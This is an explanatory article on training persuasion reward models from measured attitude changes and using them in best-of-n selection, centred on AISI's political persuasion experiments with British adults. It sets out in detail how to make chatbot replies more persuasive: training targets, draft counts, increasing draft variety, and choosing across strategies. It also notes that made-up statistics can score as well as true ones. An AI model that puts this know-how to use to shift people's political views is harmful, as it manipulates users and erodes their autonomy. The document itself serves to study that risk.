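# Reward models and best-of-n selection trained on measured persuasion outcomes

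## What is a persuasion reward model, and what does it learn from?

A persuasion reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how far a message will move a person's stated attitude. It learns from conversations with people whose attitudes researchers measured before and after. For example, an adult in Britain reads that the U.K. should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing then cost more. She answers three questions about this policy on scales from 0 to 100, with an average of 40, and types a few sentences about her reasons. Then she chats for nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade her. She answers the same three questions again, and her average is now 52. The transcript and the 12-point difference become training data. After training on tens of thousands of such conversations, the model can estimate how persuasive a possible next reply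 would be in an unfinished conversation.

Her scores are hypothetical, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used the same procedure on British adults in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, and *Science* published the results in December 2025. The experiments involved 42,357 different people; the headline count of 76,977 participants includes repeat visitors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, carried out the work with several universities to study the risk of malicious persuasion. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports little evidence so far that anyone uses such systems for this purpose at scale, and presents the experiments as a way to learn which techniques would matter if that changed.

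### Language models, reward models and how they combine

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each word or word fragment comes next. It writes by randomly drawing a word or fragment according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Since each draw is random, the same model can write different replies to the same conversation, and selecting among replies is only possible because they differ.

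Developers build such a model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches it to predict text in general. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape its behaviour. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues call any model without training aimed at persuasion a "base model", so the term includes GPT-4.5 as OpenAI released it, even though it had post-training for other purposes.

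A reward model takes a conversation x and a candidate reply y and returns a numerical score, r(x, y). The developer decides what the score measures by choosing the training data, so the same software could score politeness, accuracy, or the odds that a customer buys something.

In best-of-n selection, the language model drafts n replies to the same message, the reward model scores each one, and the person receives the reply with the highest score, r(x, y). This leaves the language model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues, who call the method best-of-k re-ranking, drew 12 candidates per turn in one experiment and 20 in another. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores to change the weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable, and the trained model can then reply without the reward model. Both methods depend on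 the reward model giving higher scores to replies that actually persuade people more.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

The three questions ask whether the participant opposes or supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" answer before averaging. This reduces the effect of careless answering, since someone who enters 90 for everything gets an average of about 63. The attitude shift is the average after the conversation minus the average before it.

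The chatbot may not have caused all 12 points of the shift in the example. People rarely give the same answer twice on a scale this fine, and someone who happened to answer unusually low the first time will tend to answer higher the second time, even without talking to the chatbot. Writing out their reasons may also change people's answers a little. The starting point limits the shift too, because a person who begins at 95 can rise by at most five points.

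A randomized control group deals with most of this. Chance decides who meets the persuasive chatbot and who does not, so the two groups are alike on average at the outset. Both groups answer the questions twice and write down their reasons. Most control participants also chat with an AI, on one of eight harmless topics such as dogs, office work or Android phones, which means that merely spending time with a chatbot cannot account for the difference either. The persuasive effect is then

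mean final attitude of the persuasion group − mean final attitude of the control group,

in percentage points (pp). Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuasion group finishes at 60 and the control group at 52. The raw shift is 10 points and the persuasive effect is 8pp. In practice Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the difference with a regression that adjusts for each participant's initial attitude, which makes it more precise.

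Uneven dropout between the groups can bias the comparison. In the second experiment, 4.9% of the people assigned to GPT-4.5 left before the final questions, against 1.5% of the control group. If those who left were mostly people the chatbot had annoyed, the estimate would be too high. Hackenburg and colleagues checked by using each dropout's initial attitude as their final one, which assumes no change, and the key results held.

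Politeness is a harder problem. Participants who sense which view the chatbot is arguing for might report some change of opinion to please it or the researchers. Participants who chat about dogs feel no such pressure, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove this bias. The follow-up provides some evidence that the effect wasn't only politeness, which would probably not last a month. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after that time, though more than half of the effect measured on the day had gone.

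Random assignment lets researchers estimate the chatbot's average effect, but the reward model trains on individual outcomes. Nobody can observe how the woman in the example would have answered after a chat about Android phones, so her 12-point shift mixes the chatbot's influence with everything else that affected her answer. This matters less for choosing between replies, because twelve candidate replies to the same person at the same moment share her starting attitude and her tendency to drift. If these simply add a constant to the predicted outcome, they change all twelve scores equally and don't affect the ranking. To rank the replies, the model has to learn how the shift depends on the reply. That effect is probably small compared with the noise, which is one reason to collect so many conversations.

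Hackenburg and colleagues chose example conversations for SFT by how surprising the participant's shift in attitude was, rather than by its size alone. They predicted each participant's final attitude from the initial attitude, the issue, demographics and a few other measures, then kept the quarter of conversations in which the participant had moved furthest beyond the prediction.

### Three possible training signals

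A developer could also train a "persuasion" score without measuring attitudes, using raters' judgements of which text seems more persuasive or participants' approval of what they read. Models trained on these different signals might not pick the same replies.

A rater can compare many pairs of texts in the time one participant needs for a single conversation. But the rater is guessing how the texts would affect other people, and even professionals seem to guess badly. Broockman, Kalla, Caballero and Easton found that political practitioners and laypeople both predicted persuasive effects "barely better than chance" (quoted in Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*). Grow Progress is a message-testing company and has an interest in that conclusion.

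Asking the audience how persuasive a message was may work better, though researchers dispute how much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which relies on such ratings, describes both positions. Some studies find that perceived and actual persuasiveness are correlated. Critics answer that a correlation across people need not hold across messages. In an invented example, half the viewers of advertisement A rate it 5 and move by 10 points, while the other half rate it 3 and move by 4. Half the viewers of advertisement B rate it 4 and move by 12, while the other half rate it 2 and move by 6. For each advertisement, the people who gave higher ratings moved more. Yet A has the higher average rating (4 against 3) and B the larger average shift (9 points against 7), so a developer who selected on ratings would pick the less persuasive one.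 Against the critics, the paper cites work by Ma and colleagues in which vaping-prevention ads that people perceived as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Ratings evidently carry some information, but it is less clear how far that result extends to contested political questions, where viewers may rate a message by whether it supports their side.

Approval records what someone thinks of a message, which can differ from how much the message changes their attitude. Participants in the political experiments could give a reply a "thumbs up" if they found it particularly compelling, and at the end they rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation and how well the chatbot seemed to understand them. The difference between approval and attitude change is clearest at the ends of the attitude scale. Someone whose support for a policy is already at 95 may approve of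 every reply but has almost no room to move. An opponent may resent the whole exchange and approve of nothing, yet still go from 10 to 25 because one of the facts was new to her. A model trained on approval alone could well learn to tell people what they already think.

The experiments provide some indirect evidence for this gap. One of the eight prompts told the chatbot to draw out people's views and make them feel heard before arguing, a technique canvassers call deep canvassing. It persuaded significantly less than a prompt that simply told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. This is weak evidence because using a listening prompt is not the same as measuring approval, but it counts against the assumption that whatever makes a conversation pleasant also makes it persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained their reward model to predict thumbs-up marks and conversation ratings,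 to guard against overfitting, but its main task was to predict the persuasive outcome.

The great advantage of the measured shift is that it is the outcome itself, at least as people report it. But it is expensive to collect, since each number takes nine minutes of a participant's time. Conversations averaged seven turns, and a single number for the whole conversation doesn't show which reply caused the shift. It also doesn't reflect how the chatbot persuaded someone, so a made-up statistic that moves a participant by 12 points gets the same score as a true one with the same effect.

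### Where the method comes from

Reward models began with human preferences. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) cite programs that learned to play Atari games from human feedback, and then language models trained on people's ratings and comparisons to summarise and translate better and follow instructions more closely. The training signal in that work is mostly some form of human approval.

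Political campaigns separately began selecting advertisements by measured outcome, without using language models. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed all 146 experiments that US campaigns ran on the platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020 to test candidate advertisements. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and included over 500,000 respondents. Respondents were randomly assigned to see either one of the campaign's advertisements or an unrelated public-service video, and then reported how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The campaign could then air the advertisement that had done best.

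Testing is worth the money only if advertisements differ in how well they persuade, and they do, modestly. According to the corrected figures in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects on vote choice was 1.4 points in 2018. In 2020 it was 0.5 points for races below the presidency and 0.3 points for the presidential race. These amounts are small, but they are roughly half the size of the average effect, so a good advertisement can have a 50% larger effect than an ordinary one. The researchers coded the advertisements for tone, messenger, use of facts and other features that theorists and consultants think matter. The main features together explained between none and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, and those associated with stronger advertisements in 2018 often were not in 2020. O'Keefe and Hoeken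 reached a similar conclusion from a much wider set of persuasion studies in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, where the differences between alternative forms of a message were small and highly variable even after allowing for circumstances.

The campaign results suggest that there are few, if any, general rules about what makes a message persuasive, so campaigns should test their messages rather than rely on theory. A chatbot can't test each reply on a sample of voters first, because the reply responds to something the person has just written. It has to rely on a prediction of how persuasive the reply will be, and the lack of general rules may make that difficult. A reward model has some advantages over a list of coded features, though. It uses the entire text and what the person has said so far, and it only needs to be accurate within one setting over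 a few months. Only an experiment can show whether these advantages are enough.

The method of drafting many texts and sending the one with the best predicted reception came from research on agreement. Bakker and colleagues asked small groups of people in the UK to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted 16 statements that the group might endorse. For each statement, a reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree, based on what that member had written. The reward model was trained on participants' ratings of earlier statements on a seven-point scale. The main version of the system returned the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. More than 70% of the time, people preferred its statements to those from models that were only prompted. The system also outperformed a fine-tuned model without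 the ranking step.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed the idea into the Habermas Machine, which they tested with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Its reward model predicts how each group member would rank the candidate statements, and a ranked-choice count of these predictions determines the winner. When the researchers compared the system's components, this simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. The groups also ended up less divided than they began, so some people had changed their minds, although the reward model was not designed to persuade them.

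Both consensus systems take people's opinions as given and look for a statement that suits them, whereas a persuasion reward model starts with a policy position and scores replies by how far they move the person towards it. The team behind the political experiments included Christopher Summerfield, who had co-written the 2022 consensus paper, and Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin, who had co-written the study of campaign advertisements.

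## How is a reward model trained on people's attitude shifts?

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on conversations from the first of their three experiments. Most participants had two conversations. In the first, they discussed one of ten policies with one of 13 language models, ranging from a very weak one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o. In the second, they all discussed one of 697 other policies with GPT-4o. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 56,283 conversations to train on.

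### From conversations to training examples

The reward model has to score replies in the middle of a conversation, so the researchers cut every conversation into partial ones: the first turn, the first two turns, the first three, and so on to the end. A seven-turn conversation gives seven training examples. For each of them, the model had to predict:

- how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be;
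- whether the participant gave the latest message a thumbs up;
- what the participant would write next;
- how the participant would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and feeling understood.

Participants in the first experiment sent about 376,000 messages, so this procedure would produce roughly that many partial conversations and about 1.5 million prediction tasks, four for each partial conversation. These estimates come from the message counts in the supplement; the researchers don't report a total. But splitting up the conversations doesn't add any measurements of attitude, because all seven pieces of a seven-turn conversation share one final answer.

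The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot's instructions had included the participant's initial attitude and written reasons. For those conversations, the reward model's input included the same information, plus the participant's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their initial view, and sense of how important the issue was. For the other half, the input was only the conversation.

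Starting from GPT-4o probably matters a good deal, because the second round had only about 37 persuasive conversations per policy, far too few to learn from scratch what persuades people on, say, council tax. GPT-4o already learned a lot about British politics and arguments in its earlier training, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to use some of that knowledge to predict attitudes.

The paper gives two accounts of where the 56,283 conversations came from. The main text describes them as additional conversations with GPT-4o, and the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues has the same wording. According to the supplement, they are the complete chat data from the first experiment, which would include conversations with the 12 other models.

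The sample sizes fit the supplement's account better. In the first experiment, 32,336 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o ended with a measured attitude, and the total for all 13 models was 47,799. Both are well short of 56,283, but adding the control group's conversations brings the total close, to 55,480. So the training data probably included weaker models and some harmless small talk, even though the methods section calls all the conversations persuasive. The small talk would be useful for showing how far people's answers drift when nobody is trying to persuade them. The weaker models create a complication, which is discussed below under confounding.

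### Why predict anything besides persuasion?

The researchers added the last three predictions to regularize the model, which means to keep it from overfitting, or learning accidental features of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. GPT-4o is large enough to memorize many conversations. Suppose one participant mentions her allotment and finishes 31 points higher, mostly because she misread the question the first time. A model could reduce its training error by associating allotments with large shifts, but this would worsen its predictions for other participants who mention allotments.

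The risk of memorising noise is high here because each conversation supplies only one, very noisy number about persuasion. The participant's next message is a sentence or two long and contains far more information. To predict it, the model has to represent what she cares about and how she is likely to react to the last argument. All four predictions come from the same weights, so training on her next message pushes the model toward features that also help predict persuasion and leaves less capacity for memorising the noise.

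Predicting the next message can also help the reward model score the twelve candidate replies, since the participant has not yet responded to any of them. If the model can predict that one candidate would draw the reply "but I can barely pay for heating as it is", it should be able to score that candidate more accurately. The thumbs-up marks help too, because they are the only signal in the data about a particular message, whereas the four ratings and the attitude describe the whole conversation.

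This reasoning for the extra targets is plausible, but the supplement doesn't compare the model with one trained on persuasion alone, so it's unclear whether they helped much. They could also do some harm, since approval and attitude change don't always go together, although the choice among candidates used only the predicted persuasion.

### One number for seven replies

A participant's attitude shift belongs to the whole conversation, but the reward model has to judge single replies. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Cutting up the conversations is a way of dealing with it. Let Y be the participant's outcome and h everything that both sides have written so far, including the reply in question. With enough data, a model that learns to predict Y from h with the smallest squared error approaches

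V(h) = E[Y | h],

the average outcome of all conversations that begin this way. The credit for a reply is then V just after the reply minus V just before it.

In an invented example, before the chatbot has written anything, the model predicts that a woman's attitude will shift by 11 points. The chatbot opens with a general appeal about the climate, and the prediction stays at 11. She answers that she can't afford higher bills, and the prediction falls to 8. The chatbot replies with figures on insulation grants, and it rises to 10.5. The chatbot's first message gets no credit, and its second gets 2.5 points. The 3-point drop comes mostly from what the woman revealed about herself.

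Every piece of a conversation gets the same label during training. If the participant's attitude shifted by 12 points, a useless opening is labeled 12, just like the reply that changed their mind. The model can still learn that such openings make little difference, because similar ones also occur in conversations that go badly. This takes a lot of data, since the undeserved credit only averages out over many conversations.

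V is the average outcome when the rest of the conversation continues as it did in the first experiment, where nobody selected replies. A reply that sets up a strong argument two turns later therefore gets credit only if the chatbots in the training data usually went on to make that argument.

A more direct solution is to measure attitudes more often. *ToMAP* (2025) describes a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning to persuade another language model. The system measures the other model's agreement after every exchange and rewards the chatbot for the change, with gains counting for more when agreement is already high. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding together a reward for the result at the end of the conversation and a half-weighted reward for how the persuadee's beliefs develop along the way. The paper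 also compares this with training on either reward alone.

Both systems train on simulated persuadees, for whom an extra measurement takes almost no effort. Human participants would have to answer three questions after each of seven replies. That would lengthen the experiment considerably, and someone who has just entered a rating of 40 may feel committed to it a minute later. An easier compromise would be to stop a random subset of participants after two or four turns and measure their attitudes then.

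### People differ more than replies do

A reward model can predict attitude shifts quite well and still be useless for choosing replies. Suppose opponents of a policy move by 15 points on average and supporters by 3, whatever the chatbot writes. A model that uses only whether a person opposes the policy will predict new people's shifts well, but it will give twelve candidate replies to the same opponent the same score of about 15.

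This only makes the model less accurate. Confounding is worse, because it produces wrong rankings. It occurs when a type of reply tends to be given to a type of person, so that the model mistakes the person's tendency to shift for an effect of the reply. This would be hard to avoid in ordinary records of human persuasion. An experienced canvasser adapts to each person, partly in response to tone of voice and other cues that transcripts don't contain, so the replies she gives to persuadable people will look persuasive.

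The chatbot draws each reply at random, with probabilities that depend only on its instructions and the conversation so far. Two participants who have written the same things can get different replies by chance, so each turn is a small randomized experiment. This limits confounding to factors that affected the chatbot's reply but were missing from the reward model's input.

The participant's personal details could have caused this problem. If the chatbot's instructions said that someone's support for the policy was already at 80, the chatbot might write "since you already favour this", and a reward model without that number would learn to associate the phrase with people who end up high on the scale. The researchers prevented this by giving the reward model the same details wherever the chatbot had them.

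The identity of the chatbot is a bigger problem. If the supplement's account of the data is right, some training conversations came from models with little persuasive effect, as low as 1.2pp for the smallest, against 8.7pp for the strongest open-weight model. Clumsy writing is a sign of a weak model, whose later replies will also be poor, so the reward model can learn to give a clumsy reply a low score partly because of the replies that came after it. The low score is a correct prediction, but it doesn't help in choosing between twelve fluent replies from GPT-4.5. The eight persuasion strategies create the same problem, since a reply full of statistics suggests that the chatbot was instructed to use information and that more statistics will follow. The supplement doesn't mention giving the reward model the strategy or the name of the chatbot, either of which would reduce the problem.

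All of this assumes that a person's tendency to change their attitude simply adds to the effect of a reply. If opponents and supporters respond best to different replies, information about the person is useful for ranking. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) provides some evidence for this, since it found that the effect of a training method on people's attitude change depended significantly on their initial attitude. However, it compared whole models, and single replies may behave differently.

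The political experiments suggest that giving the system personal information about the participant helps a little, but they don't show that it helps by improving the ranking. In the second experiment, this information added 0.89pp and 0.94pp in the two groups of open-weight models that used the reward model, and 0.25pp and 0.02pp in the two that did not. The pattern reversed in the third experiment, with developer post-trained models, where personal information added 0.35pp with the reward model and 0.77pp without it.

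### Which outcome should the model predict?

Hackenburg and colleagues describe their reward model's target as "overall persuasive impact at conversation end", which the main text calls belief change. The supplement doesn't specify whether they used the plain difference between attitudes before and after the conversation or an adjusted version. The choice affects how much irrelevant variation the target contains.

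A regression from the second experiment shows how much of the outcome depends on where people start. For open-weight models without persuasion training, it predicts

final attitude = 19.6 + 0.79 × initial attitude.

Someone who starts at 20 should finish at about 35, a shift of 15 points, while someone who starts at 80 should finish at about 83, a shift of 3. The limits of the scale and the drift of extreme answers toward the middle both contribute to this difference. Because of these starting points, and regardless of the replies, conversations with supporters look best if the target is the final attitude, and conversations with opponents look best if it is the raw shift.

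The adjusted outcome is the final attitude minus the predicted one. The formula predicts 51.2 for the woman who started at 40 and finished at 52, so her adjusted outcome is only 0.8 points. Almost all of her 12-point shift would be expected of anybody who starts at 40 and talks to one of these chatbots. Adding variables such as age, party and issue to the regression removes some of the remaining variation between people. The researchers made this adjustment when they picked example conversations for supervised fine-tuning, so they already had the adjusted outcome.

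Subtracting a prediction based only on information from before the conversation can't distort the ranking, because the prediction is the same for all twelve candidates for one person. Adjusting for anything that happens during the conversation would be a mistake. For example, if good replies make people write longer answers, adjusting for answer length would remove part of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

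A large enough model with unlimited data wouldn't need an adjusted target, since it could learn the pattern from the participant's initial attitude. But about half of the training conversations didn't include the initial attitude, so the model had to infer it from what the person wrote. Adjusting the target in advance would make this work unnecessary in every case.

Reward models trained on human preferences, the kind that RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* describes, usually learn from comparisons instead. A rater sees two replies, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and picks the better one. The usual formula for the probability of picking y₁ is

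1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so anything that depends on x alone, such as the person's starting attitude or her general willingness to change her mind, cancels out. This would completely solve the problem of differences between people, and is how reply-ranking models normally avoid it.

Nobody can have the same conversation twice, so researchers can't compare one person's attitude shifts after two different replies. If they instead paired two people who discussed the same issue and had similar starting attitudes, and labeled the one who moved further as the winner, the label would be nearly random because people vary so much. With the spread calculated below, the person who got a reply worth two extra points would move further only 54% of the time. The comparison also discards the size of the difference, so a win by 30 points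 counts the same as a win by one.

Asking raters to compare the replies gives cleaner labels, but then the model learns which reply people prefer. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* tested several stages of training, including IPO, which learns from preferred and rejected responses. Only one hypothesis was supported, that a model fine-tuned on persuasive examples would change attitudes more than one trained only on conspiracy material (0.178 against 0.103 on the study's scale). To explain the disappointing result, the paper suggests that learning which of two responses is preferable may not directly increase the average attitude change. This is one of several possible explanations, and the experiment wasn't designed to isolate it.

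The adjusted outcome seems the best of these options for measured attitudes because it removes most of the predictable differences between people and keeps the size of each shift.

### Why the model needs so many conversations

Even after adjustment, people's final attitudes vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's replies. Hackenburg and colleagues don't report this spread for individuals, but simple arithmetic on their results gives a good estimate. In the second experiment they compared open-weight models with and without reward-model selection. The comparison included about 19,300 people in two nearly equal groups, adjusted for initial attitude, and had a standard error of 0.22pp. For two equal groups with N people in total, the standard error is 2σ/√N, where σ is the spread (the standard deviation) of individual outcomes. So

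σ = 0.22 × √19,300 / 2 ≈ 15 points.

The variance is the square of this, about 234 (using the unrounded 15.3). If half of all conversations contain a better kind of argument worth two points, the variance due to the argument is 1, or 0.4% of the total. If the argument is worth one point, the share is 0.1%. Even if conversations differed in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of two points, which would be a large spread, the replies would explain only 1.7% of the variance. A conversation has about seven replies, so each reply would explain only a fraction of that.

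By the same formula, researchers need about 1,800 conversations, half of them with a given kind of argument, to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point advantage for that argument. They need about 7,300 to detect a one-point advantage and about 29,000 for half a point. A reward model has to learn about many features of replies at once, without being given a list of them, so 56,283 conversations isn't excessive and may be a small number.

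Most studies of human persuasion in conversation are much smaller. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares its simulation with 84 human cases. In its experiment, participants tried to persuade each other in up to ten messages each and earned a dollar for every twenty percentage points they moved the other person, up to five dollars. If the outcomes were as noisy as in the political experiments, a comparison between two halves of the 84 cases would have a standard error of 3.3 points. That can be precise enough to check whether a simulation behaves roughly like people, but not nearly enough to learn which replies work best.

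### How accurate are the predictions?

There seems to be no published figure for how well the political reward model predicts the attitudes of people outside its training data. The supplement lists 1,032 conversations held back for testing supervised fine-tuning, but gives no test set or accuracy for the reward model. Other work from 2025 and 2026 also seems to contain no such figure for a model trained on measured changes in political attitudes, though a more thorough search might find one.

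The closest available result concerns persuading people to donate money. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) reports tests of three reward predictors using five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. The predictor of whether people would change their minds explained about 6% of the variance. That predictor and the one for the amount donated did significantly better than nothing, but the predictor of agreement to donate did not. Changing one's mind about a donation is different from moving on an attitude scale, so the 6% figure can't be used as an estimate of the political model's accuracy, but it gives an idea of how hard such outcomes are to predict from dialogue.

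The share of variance that the reward model explains is a poor guide to its usefulness. If replies account for 1% of the variance in attitude shifts, a model could explain 6% just by recognising persuadable people, while one that explains 1% could be ranking replies perfectly. The experiments offer better evidence, because new participants' attitudes shifted more when the reward model chose the open-weight models' replies than when there was no selection. Its rankings must therefore contain some information about which replies are more persuasive.

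Researchers with access to the conversations could test the ranking more directly. They would hold back all conversations from some participants, because most people appear twice in the data and all partial versions of a conversation share the same outcome. For each conversation held back, they would add up the credit the model assigns to the chatbot's replies, and check whether the half with more credit had higher adjusted outcomes. With 5,600 conversations, a tenth of the total, the standard error of this comparison would be about 0.4 points, small enough to detect a difference of a little over one point.

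## How does best-of-n selection turn scores into more persuasive replies?

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their reward model live during the survey. After each message from the participant, the language model writing the replies (the generator) drafted 12 answers in the second experiment or 20 in the third, and the reward model picked one. In a typical seven-turn conversation, the generator wrote 84 or 140 drafts, and the participant read seven. The generator was an ordinary model in some conditions and a model fine-tuned on persuasive conversations in others, but the selection worked the same way.

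Suppose the woman from the earlier example has just written that she can't afford higher bills, and the generator drafts four replies. The numbers below are invented. A reply's "true effect" is the average attitude shift among many people exactly like her who receive that reply and then continue the conversation without any further selection.

| Candidate reply | Score | True effect |
|---|---|---|
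| Figures on insulation grants | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| A comparison of gas and wind prices | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| A question about which bills worry her most | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Another general appeal about the climate | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Without selection she would get one of these replies at random, with an average true effect of 8.0. With selection she gets the figures on grants, whose true effect is 9.0, a gain of one point. With a perfect reward model she would have got the question, a gain of 1.6. The selected reply's score is also 1.5 points higher than its true effect. This often happens, because picking the highest score favours replies that the model overrates.

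### How large a gain to expect

The gain depends on how well the scores track the true effects, how much the replies differ, and how many drafts there are. Suppose that, across all the replies the generator might write at this point, scores and true effects are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that the true effects have standard deviation σ. Then a reply whose score is z standard deviations above average has a true effect that is, on average, ρσz above average. Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of n scores lies m(n) standard deviations above average, so

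expected gain per turn = ρ × σ × m(n).

If the replies differ with a standard deviation of one point and the correlation is 0.3, choosing from 12 drafts gains about half a point per turn. Only m(n) depends on the number of drafts, and it grows slowly:

| Drafts, n | m(n) | Gain compared with n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 63% |
| 12 | 1.63 | 100% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 115% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 154% |

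Going from 12 drafts to 20 requires two thirds more writing and scoring, and increases the persuasive gain from selection by about 15%. Doubling the gain from 12 drafts would take more than 1,000. The experiments can't confirm the 15%, because the third one changed the models as well as the number of drafts. The difference would also have been hard to detect. Selection gained 0.80pp in the third experiment, with a standard error of about 0.2pp, and by this formula 12 drafts would have gained only 0.10pp less.

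The slow growth comes partly from assuming a normal distribution, in which outstanding replies are rare and only a little better than very good ones. Suppose instead that one reply in fifty contains a strong argument and the rest are equally mediocre. A set of 12 drafts would then include a strong reply 22% of the time, and a set of 20 would include one 33% of the time, so the gain from selecting with a perfect reward model would be about 50% larger with 20 drafts than with 12. Nobody seems to have published the distribution of true effects among a chatbot's possible replies, and measuring it would be very expensive.

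The total gain from selection is the sum of the gains at each turn. The expected outcome before a reply already averages over all the replies the chatbot might send, so an unselected reply doesn't raise it, but a selected reply raises it by the gain at that turn. Later turns may add less once the chatbot has used its best arguments.

This lets us estimate ρσ from the results. In the second experiment, selection raised the persuasive effect of the open-weight models by 2.32 percentage points, or about 0.33 points for each of seven turns. Dividing by m(12) gives ρσ ≈ 0.20 points. If ρ were 0.3, the true effects of the possible replies at one turn would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. That is much smaller than the 15-point spread in people's adjusted outcomes, but a small advantage in every turn can still add up to a noticeable effect.

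### Why similar drafts limit the gain

If all twelve drafts make the same argument in slightly different words, σ is close to zero and even a perfect reward model can gain almost nothing by choosing among them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be why selection helped developer post-trained models less. Post-training often makes a model's answers more consistent, which leaves less variety to select from. For these models, the 0.80pp gain with 20 drafts implies a ρσ of about 0.06 points, less than a third of the figure for the open-weight models.

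To examine this explanation, the supplement charts the average standard deviation of the reward scores for each model. If the reward model is well calibrated, so that replies with a score of 10 have an average true effect of 10, then the standard deviation of the scores equals ρσ, and multiplying it by m(n) gives the expected gain per turn.

However, the scores may fall in a narrow range either because the drafts are equally persuasive or because they differ in ways the reward model can't detect. The second explanation is a serious possibility for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, since neither model contributed to the training data. The reward model may have learned little about what separates two excellent replies. Improving it would help only if the drafts do differ in persuasiveness.

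Researchers could tell these explanations apart by measuring variety without the reward model. They could count the distinct arguments and facts in each set of drafts. If the sets from GPT-4.5 contained as many as those from the open-weight models but received more similar scores, the reward model would more likely be the problem.

Developers can also increase the variety of drafts. The simplest way is to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely to be chosen, but this usually makes the average reply worse. With 12 drafts, raising ρσ from 0.20 to 0.25 adds 0.08 points per turn, which helps only if the average draft gets worse by less than that. Asking for a different argument in each draft might increase variety with a smaller drop in average quality.

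### Selecting within one strategy

The experiments also deliberately limited how much the drafts could vary. Each chatbot followed one of eight persuasion strategies throughout the conversation, and all the drafts at a turn came from the same instructions. A participant assigned to the storytelling strategy got the best of 12 storytelling replies, even if a reply full of statistics would have persuaded her more. This let the researchers separate the effect of selection from that of the strategy. It also meant that the reward model could never switch to a better strategy, so Hackenburg and colleagues think their estimate is probably a lower bound on what reward models can do.

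Drafts from all eight strategies would vary more than drafts from one, because the variance between strategies adds to the variance within them. If the standard deviation between strategies is half that within a strategy, the total standard deviation rises by about 12% (a factor of √1.25). The gain from selection rises by the same proportion if the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

Accuracy might well improve, since differences between strategies are probably easier to learn than differences between replies that use the same one. The first experiment assigned roughly 6,000 conversations to each strategy, which is enough to show that some of them work better. The differences were also fairly large. Across all three experiments, instructions to use facts and evidence were 2.29pp more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive, and the next best strategy was 1.37pp more persuasive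 than the plain instruction.

The lower bound is convincing for a chatbot with randomly assigned strategies, but a campaign wouldn't assign them at random. It could run one experiment, find that facts work best, and give every chatbot that instruction. It would then get part of the extra gain from selecting across strategies without a reward model. The reward model would add something only if the best strategy varied from person to person or from turn to turn, and the experiments didn't test selection of this kind.

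### How far selection moves the chatbot

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much selection changes the replies people receive. If π(y) is the probability that the generator writes reply y, and πₙ(y) is the probability that y is the reply sent after selection, the KL divergence is the average of ln(πₙ(y)/π(y)) over the replies sent. It is measured in nats, and one nat means that a typical sent reply is about 2.7 times as likely with selection as without it.

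To calculate it for best-of-n selection, describe each reply by u, the share of the generator's possible replies that score lower. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n drafts do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.57 nats for 12 drafts and 2.05 for 20. The formula doesn't include the reward model's accuracy, so a reward model with useless scores would change the chatbot's replies as much as a good one, without making them more persuasive.

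By the same calculation, the density never exceeds n, so choosing from 12 drafts in one turn can make a reply at most 12 times as likely. If the generator would invent a particular statistic once in a million replies, selection can raise this to at most 12 in a million, and it can't produce anything the generator would never write.

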